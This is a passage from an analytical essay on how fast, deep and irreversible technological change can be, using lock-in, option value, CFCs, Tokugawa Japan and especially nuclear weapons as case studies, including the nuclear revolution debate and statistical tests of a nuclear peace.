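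Speed is still worth recording because the same change can do much more harm if it happens quickly. Suppose that a machine halves the number of jobs in an occupation where careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread. If this takes 20 years, employers can make the whole cut by not replacing workers who retire. If it takes four years, only a tenth of the workers retire, and another 40% of the original workforce have to find other work. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone raise this concern about AI, which they think could spread faster than electricity did because people can build it into information technology they already have.

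### Deep, system-wide and quick

The governance researchers Termeer, Dewulf and Biesbroek make a stronger claim about speed. In *Three archetypical governance pathways for transformative change toward sustainability* (2024), they contend that change cannot be deep, system-wide and quick at the same time. A government has to start with two of these and let the other follow, which gives three pathways:

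- "Big Plans" start deep and system-wide but take a long time, as with large flood defences.
- "Small Wins" start deep and quick but cover little ground, as when a community takes over the conservation of its own land.
- "Rule Changes" start system-wide and quick but shallow. The example is the European Union's Emissions Trading System, which put a price on carbon without first changing how anyone thought about energy.

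The reasoning behind such a trade-off comes largely from the study of organisations. In this literature, deep change means that people give up the assumptions behind what they do. They have to experiment and unlearn old routines, which a head office cannot bring about everywhere with a standard instruction. A change that covers the whole system is also more visible, so it attracts more opponents, who press for something closer to what they had before.

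The argument so far concerns change that somebody is trying to steer, but nobody planned the overall spread of the electric motor. Maastricht University's *Transformations* distinguishes purposeful transitions from emergent ones but questions how useful the distinction is, since people steer and resist change of every kind. The argument's point about learning applies well to technology, as the factory owners who kept their shafts and belts show. Its point about opposition applies less well, because a technology can spread through millions of separate purchases without any single decision for opponents to block.

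Familiar technologies fit the triangle. Electricity was deep and broad but slow. The atomic bomb changed great-power war quickly but had little effect on most other domains. 4G reached whole countries quickly but mostly improved services that people already had. These cases are weak support for the claim, because "deep" and "quick" are loose enough for a defender to reclassify almost any exception. For example, the lockdowns of early 2020 look like an exception, since governments changed how billions of people worked, studied and travelled within weeks. A defender could answer that the change was not deep because most people's underlying assumptions stayed the same, and much of daily life did later return to normal.

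The trade-off is therefore best read as a tendency. It arises because large changes are slow when people first have to build and learn many other things. A technology could be an exception if it needed few such additions or if most of them were already in place.

### What counts as irreversible

The word "irreversible" can describe every change, because time runs in one direction, or almost none, because nearly anything can be reversed with enough effort. Writers often don't specify what they mean by it. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility*, a review of environmental and ecological research, reports that about three-quarters of the articles that made substantive use of the terms never defined them.

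In *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, Verbruggen (2013) defines reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". It comes in degrees and depends on how long the effects last, how much it costs to revoke them, and whether anything can substitute for what was lost. Whether something counts as a substitute depends on what people value. A new bridge replaces an old one for a driver who wants to cross the river, but perhaps not for someone who loved the old bridge.

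Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone build on Verbruggen but turn the scale into a yes-or-no test. A change is practically irreversible if no motivated group could reverse it with the will, knowledge and resources it has by the time the change has occurred. This avoids arguments about what is possible in principle. The test doesn't imply that irreversible changes are bad. Many people would be glad if the eradication of smallpox were irreversible, for example.

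The test does not specify how large the group may be. No single country could have repaired the ozone layer, but most of the world's governments acting together could stop the damage. If "any motivated group" includes all governments at once, very few uses of technology are irreversible. Many more are irreversible if the phrase means groups that exist and want the reversal, because the governments that could act often do not want to. The second reading is closer to the test's purpose, because the test mentions will as well as knowledge and resources.

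Reversing a technology can also mean stopping its use, losing the ability to make it, or repairing the damage it did. Any of these can happen without the others, and most disputes about whether a technology is reversible are between people who have different meanings in mind.

### What makes change hard to undo

Dependence is the simplest mechanism of irreversibility. When a technology works well, people let the alternatives decay or, in Verbruggen's terms, the substitutes disappear. After electrification, factories scrapped their steam engines, and towns stopped keeping horses, stables and lamplighters. Going back becomes harder each year, even if the technology does not improve.

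Changed incentives can hold a technology in place even when nobody depends on it for daily life. Suppose two rival states would each rather both be disarmed than both be armed, but each fears most being the only one without weapons. Neither will disarm alone. If they trust each other's inspections, a treaty can solve the problem. If each would also like to be the only one armed, the treaty needs penalties as well, because each has a reason to cheat. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put nuclear weapons in this category because the weapons altered the calculations behind any war between great powers.

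The economist Brian Arthur described a third mechanism, lock-in, in 1989. In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete, and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it. In a simple version, half of all buyers prefer A by 5 points, the other half prefer B by 5 points, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 point to its value. Buyers arrive one by one in random order, and at first they all choose their favourite. Once A is 6 adopters ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everyone chooses A from then on. The same can happen with B. With these numbers, one technology locks in after 36 buyers on average, and chance determines which one.

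Once a thousand more people have bought one technology, any one of them would be foolish to switch alone, although the whole group might be just as happy with the other. A group that could switch together might therefore overcome this lock-in.

The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which its makers patented in 1878. In a 1985 article, David argued that typists learned the layout because offices had the machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have disputed the evidence for the common belief that other layouts are faster, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the idea of lock-in without assuming that the losing path was better. The keyboard also shows that a change can be very hard to reverse and matter very little. A phone could easily display any layout, yet most people who type in English still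 use QWERTY out of habit.

Finally, knowledge tends to outlast the objects people make with it. Even if a machine and its drawings are destroyed, the engineers still know how to build it. Information that anyone can copy, such as a published formula or the released weights of an AI model (the numbers that determine its behaviour), is especially hard to withdraw.

### Two attempts at reversal

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns is the best-known case of a society that supposedly gave up a weapon. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. The Tokugawa government, which took power in 1603, restricted who could make guns. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin presented this as a return to the sword.

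The story is overstated. Regional lords kept guns in their armouries, and farmers used them to protect crops from boar and deer. Wars in which armies needed guns largely disappeared, because one government now dominated the country and few foreigners threatened it. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese leaders hurried to buy and build modern weapons. Japan had reduced its use of guns for more than two centuries without forgetting how to make them, and the reduction ended when the incentives changed.

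Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a more convincing case. Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams until scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments ended almost all new production, in rich countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010. Dependence on CFCs did not prevent this, because chemists had found substitutes that let people keep using refrigerators. The treaty also made staying out less attractive by restricting trade in CFCs with non-members.

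Banning CFCs did not erase the knowledge of how to make them. After 2012, scientists measured an unexpected rise in emissions of one, CFC-11, and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again by 2019. Governments could enforce the ban partly because air samples reveal large-scale cheating. The damage lasts long after production stops, and scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until about the 2060s.

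Neither reversal required people to lose the knowledge behind the technology. Japan's government had few rivals, while CFCs had cheap substitutes and treaty violations could be detected reliably. Nuclear weapons have none of these advantages, so a case for reversing them has to rest on something else.

### Can nuclear weapons be uninvented?

People often say that nuclear disarmament could never last, because nobody can uninvent the bomb. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that in an important but qualified sense somebody could. Their case rests on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. The argument has four steps:

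1. Designing and building nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as physics.
2. Tacit knowledge exists only in people, who pass it on by working together.
3. If design work stops for long enough, the people who have it will die without successors.
4. Anyone who later wanted the weapons would then have to go through something like the original invention again, even with the textbooks and drawings to hand.

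*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarised their evidence for a newspaper. Physicists on the wartime American programme had expected bomb design to be easy once they had the nuclear material, but the design laboratory at Los Alamos grew to several thousand staff. The Soviet Union then tried to copy the American bomb. The spy Klaus Fuchs had supplied a sketch, measurements and a detailed description in June 1945, and Stalin gave the work top priority. The copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the bomb they were trying to copy, and its design turned out noticeably different.

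MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed weapons designers at the two main American laboratories. By then the laboratories used computer programs of up to a million lines to predict how a weapon would explode, but the designers insisted that the programs did not replace human judgment. Only a few dozen people in the country had all the experience that judgment required.

The evidence from copying is striking but hard to interpret. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so the four years measure much more than how hard it is to learn to design a bomb. A better test would be a country that already had the nuclear material and lacked only the designers. The interviews have a different weakness, because experts have a motive to believe that nobody could replace them.

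New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament* replies that people who built nuclear weapons from scratch once could build them again, and far more easily, since everyone now knows that they are possible and many people know roughly how to make them. The Soviet engineers had both advantages and were no faster than the Americans, which counts against the claim that rebuilding would be easier. But they had only 1940s tools, and a future programme would have better ones.

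Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts that in the 1960s the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked three young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified information. They produced a design that experts considered credible. The experiment shows that capable outsiders can recover much of the explicit knowledge. It is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because the physicists did not have to make the nuclear material or build the device.

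MacKenzie and Spinardi concede the point most damaging to the case for uninvention. They found nothing to rule out people willing to take short cuts building a crude device fairly quickly. The Hiroshima bomb used the simplest design, in which a gun fires one piece of enriched uranium into another, and the Americans were confident enough in it to use the bomb without a full test. The main barrier to building a bomb of this kind is getting the enriched uranium. By MacKenzie and Spinardi's account, the Hiroshima bomb killed 80,000 people in an instant. Uninvention is therefore plausible for compact modern warheads, but much less so for simpler weapons that could still destroy a city.

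People with tacit knowledge can also take it to another country. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* uses MacKenzie and Spinardi's distinction to consider where a country that wants nuclear weapons might find skilled workers, such as former Soviet weapons scientists. As long as any country keeps experienced designers, another might be able to hire them. For the knowledge to be lost, the skills would have to lapse in every country for roughly the length of a working life.

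Some advocates of disarmament think the argument about knowledge is irrelevant. A speaker at the Carnegie Council accepts that nobody can disinvent nuclear weapons but argues that people abandon technologies without disinventing them. People still know how to make a penny-farthing, the Victorian bicycle with one huge front wheel. The comparison is only partly right, because people dropped the penny-farthing when something better came along. A cyclist who kept one also gained no power over the rest, whereas a state that kept a few nuclear weapons in a disarmed world might gain a great deal.

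South Africa is the only country that built its own nuclear weapons and then gave them all up. It had completed six simple gun-type bombs when President F. W. de Klerk's government decided to end the programme. Workers took the bombs apart in 1990 and 1991, recast the uranium and destroyed design documents. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, de Klerk disclosed the programme in 1993, and international inspectors checked the account. So a single motivated government eliminated its own nuclear arsenal within a few years.

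South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons when its reasons for having them were disappearing. The Cold War was ending, foreign troops were leaving Angola, and the white minority government was about to negotiate an end to its own rule. The country could still have rebuilt the weapons, because it kept the enriched uranium, many of its specialists were still alive, and its design was of the kind that depends least on rare skills. The case is therefore good evidence that incentives can reverse, but almost no evidence on whether knowledge can decay. South Africa's disarmament also did not change the position of any other nuclear state.

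Nuclear deterrence might partly survive disarmament. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* discusses "weaponless deterrence", in which states without nuclear weapons deter each other by being able to make them again. Christopher Ford of the Hudson Institute examined the idea in 2010. Its stability would depend on how long rebuilding takes. If every state needed ten years, the others would have time to notice and respond, but if one needed only a month, a crisis could start a race to rearm.

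On MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, letting skills die out would not make disarmament permanent, but it could lengthen the time needed to rearm. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats disarmament as dismantling the whole weapons complex, not only the warheads. On Verbruggen's scale, nuclear weapons could become considerably more reversible. But by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's test they remain practically irreversible, mainly because no group that wants to abolish them can change the incentives of all the states that have them.

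### What irreversibility does to a decision

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why even a decision-maker who is not averse to risk should treat an irreversible choice differently from a reversible one. A choice that leaves other choices open has extra value, now usually called option value, because people may later learn something that changes their minds.

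Suppose a government can approve a new technology now or wait for one period. Approving it now brings a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second period, the technology is equally likely to bring a benefit of 60 or a loss of 40. The government will find out which before the second period begins, whether it approves the technology now or waits.

| Choice | If it turns out well | If it turns out badly | Average |
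|---|---|---|---|
| Approve now, with no way back | 10 + 60 = 70 | 10 − 40 = −30 | 20 |
| Wait, then approve only if the news is good | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Approve now, and withdraw free of charge if the news is bad | 10 + 60 = 70 | 10 | 40 |

Waiting is worth 30, compared with an average gain of 20 from approving the technology at once. Waiting gives up the early benefit of 10 but avoids an even chance of losing 40, which is worth 20. An official who looked only at the first row would see the gain of 20 and approve. If the early benefit were 25, approving at once would be worth 35, and the government should go ahead even though it could never reverse the decision. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to wait, but other considerations can outweigh it.

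The example also shows why degrees of reversibility matter. If withdrawal costs k instead of being free, approving now is worth 40 − k/2, because the government pays k half the time. This is better than waiting if k is below 20 and worse if k is above 20. Once k reaches 40, withdrawal costs as much as the harm it would prevent, so the technology is effectively irreversible. Making a technology cheaper to withdraw can therefore justify approving it sooner.

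Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a precautionary principle based on this logic, under which people pay a premium to keep flexibility while they gather information. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* contrasts option value with a view from environmental ethics that some losses are different in kind from others. Someone who considers a species' extinction such a loss would object to entering it in the table as −40, however carefully that number was chosen. This is again Verbruggen's question about substitutes, which calculation cannot settle.

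For new technologies, the weakest assumption is that the news arrives whatever the government does. People often learn what a technology does only by using it. If the government learned nothing by waiting, it would face the same gamble in the second period, worth 10 on average, so approving at once, worth 20, would be better. Waiting also preserves less if other countries go ahead and their choices affect everyone.

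A small trial can be better than either. Suppose the government approves the technology at a tenth of full scale and expands it only if the results are good. The average value is then 1 + 30 − 2 = 29, almost as much as waiting for free information. This works only if the harm from the trial stays at a tenth of the full harm, as it would for a new refrigerant tried in one town but not for a trial that gives the whole world the recipe for a weapon.

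## Nuclear weapons: were they deep and narrow?

Calling nuclear weapons deep but narrow implies that they were an exceptional advance in what a weapon could do, that this advance changed how great powers treat one another, and that it changed little outside war and diplomacy. The technical advance is easy to establish. Its effect on relations between great powers is much harder to prove than most people assume, and the effects of nuclear weapons will stay narrow only as long as nobody fights a large nuclear war.

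### The size of the jump

The research group AI Impacts, which looks for sudden breaks in the history of technology, estimated the size of the advance in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*. It compared explosives by their relative effectiveness factor, the mass of TNT that explodes with the same force as one kilogram of the explosive. The group assumed that explosives had been improving at a constant percentage rate and calculated that, at that rate, the improvement to "Fat Man", the plutonium bomb that destroyed much of Nagasaki, would have taken around 7,000 years.

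Gunpowder, which dates from about the year 800, has roughly 0.5 times the explosive power of TNT per kilogram. Hexanitrobenzene, the best chemical explosive before the bomb, has roughly 1.8 times the power of TNT, so explosive power per kilogram rose 3.6-fold in about 1,140 years. Fat Man weighed about 4.7 tonnes, including its casing, and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT. Per kilogram, it was therefore about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT and 2,500 times as powerful as hexanitrobenzene. A 2,500-fold increase equals about 6.1 successive 3.6-fold increases (ln 2,500 ÷ ln 3.6), which would have taken about 7,000 years at the earlier rate.

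That figure is large partly because explosives had improved so little before. If they had been getting 1% better every year, the same jump would have equalled less than 800 years of progress. But AI Impacts still got more than 3,000 years when it tried two other trends, a straight line and an exponential curve that left out the early gunpowder figure.

Explosive power per dollar is another matter. AI Impacts found few prices for explosives from before the Second World War, but the ones it found, converted to 2014 dollars, show no jump at all:

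| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One additional early atomic bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
| Average early atomic bomb, development included, 1946 | $111,000 |
| Planned American weapons, 2013 | $400 |

These numbers are rough. The cost of an additional early bomb comes from an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral that the bomb had cost about $25 million. The figures for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the explosive, while the nuclear figures cover whole bombs, so the comparison understates the relative cost of the older weapons. Even so, the first atomic bombs clearly did not make explosions much cheaper. Costs fell later, although the 2013 figure may be too low for a new weapon because the plan seems to have included refurbished ones.

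The two measures give different answers because a bomb's power per kilogram depends mostly on physics, while its price depends on the industry needed to make the material. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, points out that fissioning a kilogram of uranium can release about 80 million megajoules, compared with 4.6 for a kilogram of TNT, and that no fuel falls in the wide gap between the best chemical sources of energy and the weakest nuclear ones. Engineers also could not work up to the bomb gradually, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, the critical mass. Even the American Davy Crockett, which a reader of Grace's article cited as a counterexample because it yielded only around 10 tons of TNT, had hundreds of times more explosive power per kilogram than TNT. Getting the material was the expensive part. About 90% of the cost of the Manhattan Project,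 the wartime American bomb programme, went on building factories and producing uranium and plutonium.

A general also cares how many aircraft an attack needs, which neither measure quite captures. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, notes that an atomic bomb needs one aircraft where small bombs need many, and that aircraft and crews seem to have cost far more than the bombs they carried. In one night in March 1945, 279 American bombers burned much of Tokyo with under 2,000 tons of bombs and killed about 100,000 people. A single bomber carried the Hiroshima bomb, which killed a similar number.

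*The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online post, estimates that atomic bombs cost about as much per death as firebombing during the war, including the cost of the Manhattan Project. By 1950, when the American stockpile had passed 100 bombs, it estimates that they cost about a tenth as much.

Most physicists thought a bomb was plausible by about 1939, soon after the discovery of fission. The United States tested its first on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union followed on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted a little over four years. The United States achieved less with it than the jump in explosive power would suggest. Several commenters on the post doubt that it could have used the lead to defeat the Soviet Union. It had fewer than 100 bombs as late as 1948, and slow propeller-driven aircraft would have had to carry them past Soviet jet fighters. The monopoly also didn't prevent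 the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin that year.

Much of what people now associate with nuclear weapons came afterwards. In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb hundreds of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union had its own by 1955. Missiles that could carry such weapons between continents began to appear in 1957. There was never a time when only one of the two countries could destroy the other in an afternoon.

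### The nuclear revolution

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* describes how Bernard Brodie, a naval theorist at Yale, stopped studying sea power within days of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 and began a book on nuclear strategy, *The Absolute Weapon*. In the book's most famous passage, Brodie wrote that the military's chief purpose had so far been to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

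The reasoning began with air defence. Before the bomb, fighters and anti-aircraft guns could be extremely effective against bombers, as Brodie (1946) explained in *Implications for Military Policy*. Germany's long-range rockets got through, but they were inaccurate and cost too much for the damage each one did. A defender who shot down nine bombers in ten would have ruined a conventional air campaign, but would still lose a city if the tenth carried an atomic bomb.

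Brodie was more careful than his famous line suggests. In passages that Arms Control Wonk (2012) reprints, he warns that the bomb will encourage aggression if attackers don't have to fear retaliation in kind, so a country's first task is to make sure it can strike back. He adds that the bomb might deter direct attacks on great powers without preventing the crises that usually lead to war.

Later scholars built a larger theory on this, the theory of the nuclear revolution, which Green, in *The Revolution that Failed*, describes as reaching its full form in the 1980s and becoming the dominant account of nuclear politics. In outline, it runs:

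1. If each side can absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker, neither can win a nuclear war.
2. Any large conventional war between them might escalate to a nuclear one, so neither will start it.
3. If nobody can win, then more weapons, more allies and more territory add little to a country's safety, and rivals can largely stop competing for them.

The political scientist Robert Jervis, one of the theory's main defenders, argued in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the weapons were distinctive because of "mutual kill", the fact that neither side could escape devastation, rather than their sheer destructive power. Britain and France came out of the Second World War worse off than they went in, but much better off than if Hitler had won, so it made sense for them to fight. After an all-out nuclear war, neither side would be better off than if it had let the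 other win. Speed matters too, because a conventional war has to last a long time to do enormous damage, which gives governments a chance to negotiate before their losses become unbearable. Nobody who starts a small war against a nuclear power can be certain of having that chance.

Jervis was answering the political scientist John Mueller, who accepts that the great powers have been at peace but denies that the bomb explains it. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, Mueller gives other reasons why no third world war broke out. People remembered the second, which had killed some 50 million. The two countries able to start a third had both emerged from the second dominant in their own regions and fairly satisfied. Soviet doctrine favoured revolution and subversion over direct conquest. Leaders on both sides believed that even a conventional war could escalate intolerably. Mueller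 thinks American industry alone would have deterred Stalin from invading western Europe, since the United States had sent the Soviet Union more than 400,000 trucks and 16 million pairs of boots while fighting two enemies itself.

Mueller compares nuclear and conventional war to jumping from the 50th floor and the 5th floor. The higher jump is more terrifying, but hardly anyone who finds life worth living will try either. Jervis replies that most people in the defeated Axis countries survived defeat, and many later prospered. Conventional deterrence also fails whenever a leader expects to win quickly, as Germany did in 1940 and Israel did in 1967.

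This last argument is hard for Mueller to answer, because on Mueller's own account the governments that started both world wars believed they could avoid a long war of attrition. Nuclear weapons make that belief much harder to sustain. But Mueller only needs to show that the United States and the Soviet Union had no strong reason to fight each other, not that conventional weapons would deter everybody. Nobody can test this directly, since the Cold War happened only once.

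Even Mueller allowed that the bomb may have substantially affected political rhetoric, public debate, defence budgets and military planning. Thirty years later, in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, he complained that officials had worried far too much about nuclear matters and had distorted foreign and security policy as a result. That is a fairly deep effect on policy, though it works through people's beliefs about the weapons.

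The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press dispute a different part of the theory. *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) accepts that nuclear weapons make major war between their owners less likely. But Lieber and Press are puzzled that nuclear-armed states went on behaving like earlier great powers in nearly every other way. These states raced to build better weapons, gathered allies and worried about strategic territory, although according to the theory they could have given all of this up.

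Lieber and Press think the governments had good reasons. An arsenal that could survive a surprise attack in one decade may not survive one in the next, because missiles become more accurate and sensors find what used to be hidden. They also count artificial intelligence among the technologies now weakening the nuclear stalemate. A small arsenal discourages attack in peacetime, but it can endanger its owner once a war has begun, because the enemy then has a strong reason to destroy it before its owner can use it.

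If Lieber and Press are right, nuclear weapons changed the odds of large-scale war between great powers but left much of the rivalry surrounding the decision to fight unchanged. The deep change would then be narrower than "war" or "international relations", and the weapons would be both less deep and narrower than the nuclear revolution theory implies.

### Testing for a nuclear peace

The long peace since 1945 is weaker evidence than it looks that nuclear weapons prevent great-power war. In the few centuries before 1945, great powers fought each other roughly twice a century, which is a risk of about 2% a year. If that risk had never changed, the chance of no such war between 1945 and 2026 would be about 19% (0.98^81). If the fighting between American and Chinese troops in Korea counts as a great-power war, the peace has been shorter and the evidence is weaker still.

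Political scientists have looked for more evidence by studying every pair of countries, year by year. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) compared pairs in which both countries, only one or neither had nuclear weapons. When only one country had them, disputes and wars were both more likely. When both did, war was much less likely, but the two countries took more risks in lesser disputes. Scholars call this combination the stability-instability paradox. Neither side expects a small fight to become a nuclear war, so small fights become safer to start.

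According to Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, the earlier work implied that two nuclear-armed countries were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. In a post about their replication, Bell and Miller (2013) attribute this figure to a computational error. Estimates this large are a common warning sign in logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes. The method estimates a coefficient b and multiplies the odds of war by e to the power of b. If a group contains no wars, the best fit is odds of zero, which requires b to be minus infinity, and the software may stop at some large negative number instead. A coefficient of about −14.8 would produce the 2.7 million figure.

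With what they considered better methods, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear-armed countries were not significantly less likely to fight wars than pairs without the weapons. Many nuclear-armed pairs have other reasons for peace, including distance and the damage any war between great powers would do. The paradox also disappeared once they accounted for how often the two countries had fought before either went nuclear. They still found that nuclear-armed countries tended to get into low-level conflicts with non-nuclear ones, mostly ones they had not fought before, and they attributed this to countries widening their interests after getting the bomb. But a later reanalysis, *Does the bomb really embolden?*, found the tendency much less robust than they had claimed.

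A finding that nuclear-armed pairs of countries are "not significantly less likely" to fight does not show that the weapons have no effect, because the evidence on such pairs is limited. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) counts only 44 pairs in which both countries had nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2010. These provide 1,115 pair-years of evidence, compared with 513,622 for pairs in which neither country had them. If countries like these would fight an average of one war every 500 pair-years without nuclear weapons, we would expect 2.2 wars in 1,115 pair-years, but there would still be about a 35% chance of one or none. A record of few or no wars could therefore easily be luck, and an analyst could just as easily miss a real effect.

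The 44 nuclear-armed pairs also differ from one another. Twenty-five of them, such as Britain and France, had no recorded conflict, and nobody thinks nuclear weapons are the reason Britain and France don't fight. Based on Bailo and Goldsmith's figures, five pairs account for roughly 85% of all conflict between nuclear-armed countries, and India and Pakistan alone account for more than a quarter. The problem is worse in the comparison group, which includes pairs such as Tanzania and Turkey, whose lack of conflict is not evidence about deterrence.

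Bailo and Goldsmith tried to get round this by studying three rivalries closely: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. They compared each rivalry after it went nuclear with a weighted mix of other pairs of countries whose record had tracked the rivals' own until then. Only one of the three pairs of rivals fought more than its comparison group in the way the paradox predicts.

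The answer may also depend on whether indirect conflict counts as fighting. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) added indirect conflict to the data and found that pairs of nuclear-armed countries are significantly more likely to engage in it. If that result holds up, some of the violence the weapons prevented between their owners moved elsewhere, as critics of the Cold War's proxy wars have long suspected.

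Some historians think the statistical approach is misguided. Good Authority's *How worried should U.S. policymakers be about nuclear blackmail?* reports Francis Gavin's argument that the models omit causes that are hard to quantify, and that their users have not shown the supposed mechanisms at work in actual crises.

The record of India and Pakistan is perhaps more informative than any regression. The two countries fought wars in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026) lists the Kargil conflict of 1999 and then crises in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025, but no full-scale war. Kargil killed more than 1,000 people, so by the usual definition it was a war between two nuclear-armed countries, but the fighting stayed confined to a stretch of mountains. Analysts disagree about whether India held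 back for fear of Pakistan's bomb or out of concern for international opinion, and Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that the available evidence can settle it.

Nuclear weapons have probably made large wars between their owners rarer, though this is not proven, and they would indisputably make such a war vastly worse. The case for calling them deep is strongest when it rests on both effects, because a government deciding whether to fight a nuclear rival faces a choice that no government faced before 1945, even if it would often have chosen peace without nuclear weapons.

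### Looking for peaceful uses

Nuclear weapons stayed in the military domain even though the US government tried to find civilian uses for nuclear explosions. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission set up Project Plowshare for this purpose, and its scientists proposed blasting a harbour out of the Alaskan coast and a new canal across Central America. In 1962 a test called Sedan dug a crater about 390 metres wide and 100 metres deep in the Nevada desert, but it also spread fallout across several states.

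The project then turned to natural gas. Between 1967 and 1973, engineers set off explosions deep under New Mexico and Colorado to crack open rock that held gas too tightly for ordinary wells. The explosions released gas, but it contained radioactive material, and nobody wanted to pipe it into homes. The government closed Plowshare in 1977 after 27 tests, none of which had led to a commercial use.

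The Soviet programme was larger and more successful. Between 1965 and 1988 Soviet engineers carried out more than 120 explosions for civilian purposes. They used the shock waves to map deep layers of rock, and hollowed out caverns for storing fuel. In 1966 they used a 30-kiloton device to pinch shut a gas well in Uzbekistan that had been burning for almost three years, and they later put out other wells the same way. But runaway gas wells are rare, and cheaper, non-radioactive methods could do most of the other jobs.

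Politics also played a part. Governments could not easily tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test, a problem that India made obvious in 1974 by describing its first nuclear test as peaceful. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, would prohibit both. But the main obstacle was probably that nuclear explosives suit very few tasks other than destroying things, because they release a huge amount of energy in an instant and cannot be used in small doses.

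Reactors release the same energy slowly and have a much bigger market. Nuclear power supplied about 9% of the world's electricity in 2024, down from a peak of around 17.5% in 1996. In France it supplies about two-thirds. Electricity is only about a fifth of the world's final energy use, so nuclear power's share of the total is closer to 2%.

It is debatable whether nuclear power belongs in the profile of nuclear weapons. The first reactors made plutonium for bombs, and the most common type of power reactor descends from one that the US Navy developed for submarines. But a country can have either technology without the other. Even if nuclear power does count, it adds more breadth than depth, because electrical appliances work the same way whatever the power station runs on. Its main benefit, which is easy to overlook, is that it replaces fuels that pollute the air. Pushker Kharecha and James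 Hansen estimated in 2013 that this had prevented about 1.8 million deaths.

### What spread beyond the military

The best evidence against narrowness is that nuclear weapons changed American law and government without being used. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 officials went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its writer had pieced together from public sources. They dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The historian Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the weapon also changed how the American constitution works in practice, because it let one person start a war that would be over before Congress could meet.

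Nuclear weapons also took up a large share of public spending. AI Impacts quotes *Atomic Audit*, a study that put the cost of American nuclear weapons over half a century at more than $5 trillion, roughly a tenth of all federal spending in the period. This overstates the net cost, since American leaders in the 1950s bought nuclear weapons partly to avoid paying for larger armies, though according to the study nobody ever checked whether this saved money. High spending also doesn't imply a broad effect. Most of the money stayed inside the defence industry, and the main effect elsewhere was that taxpayers went without whatever they would otherwise have bought.

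Nuclear weapons contributed to the development of computing. The first substantial problem run on ENIAC, the American electronic computer completed in 1945, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. The weapons laboratories bought some of the world's fastest computers for decades afterwards, and IBM built its Stretch computer of 1961 for Los Alamos. Fear of Soviet nuclear bombers also led the US Air Force to pay for SAGE, a network of air-defence computers, and thousands of people learned to program by working on it.

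Nuclear weapons funding clearly brought some of this forward, but it is much less clear that computers would have stayed rare without it. The US Army had commissioned ENIAC in 1943 to calculate the paths of artillery shells, and banks, insurers and census offices all had good reasons to want such machines. Crediting the breadth of computing to nuclear weapons would also count the same effects on both sides of a comparison between nuclear weapons and information technology.

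Radioactive fallout did reach everybody. Countries carried out more than 500 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, most of them before the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop. At its peak that year, fallout raised the average person's radiation dose about 5% above the natural level. The effect was far greater for the people of Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, who left their home in 1946 to make way for American tests and have never been able to resettle it permanently.

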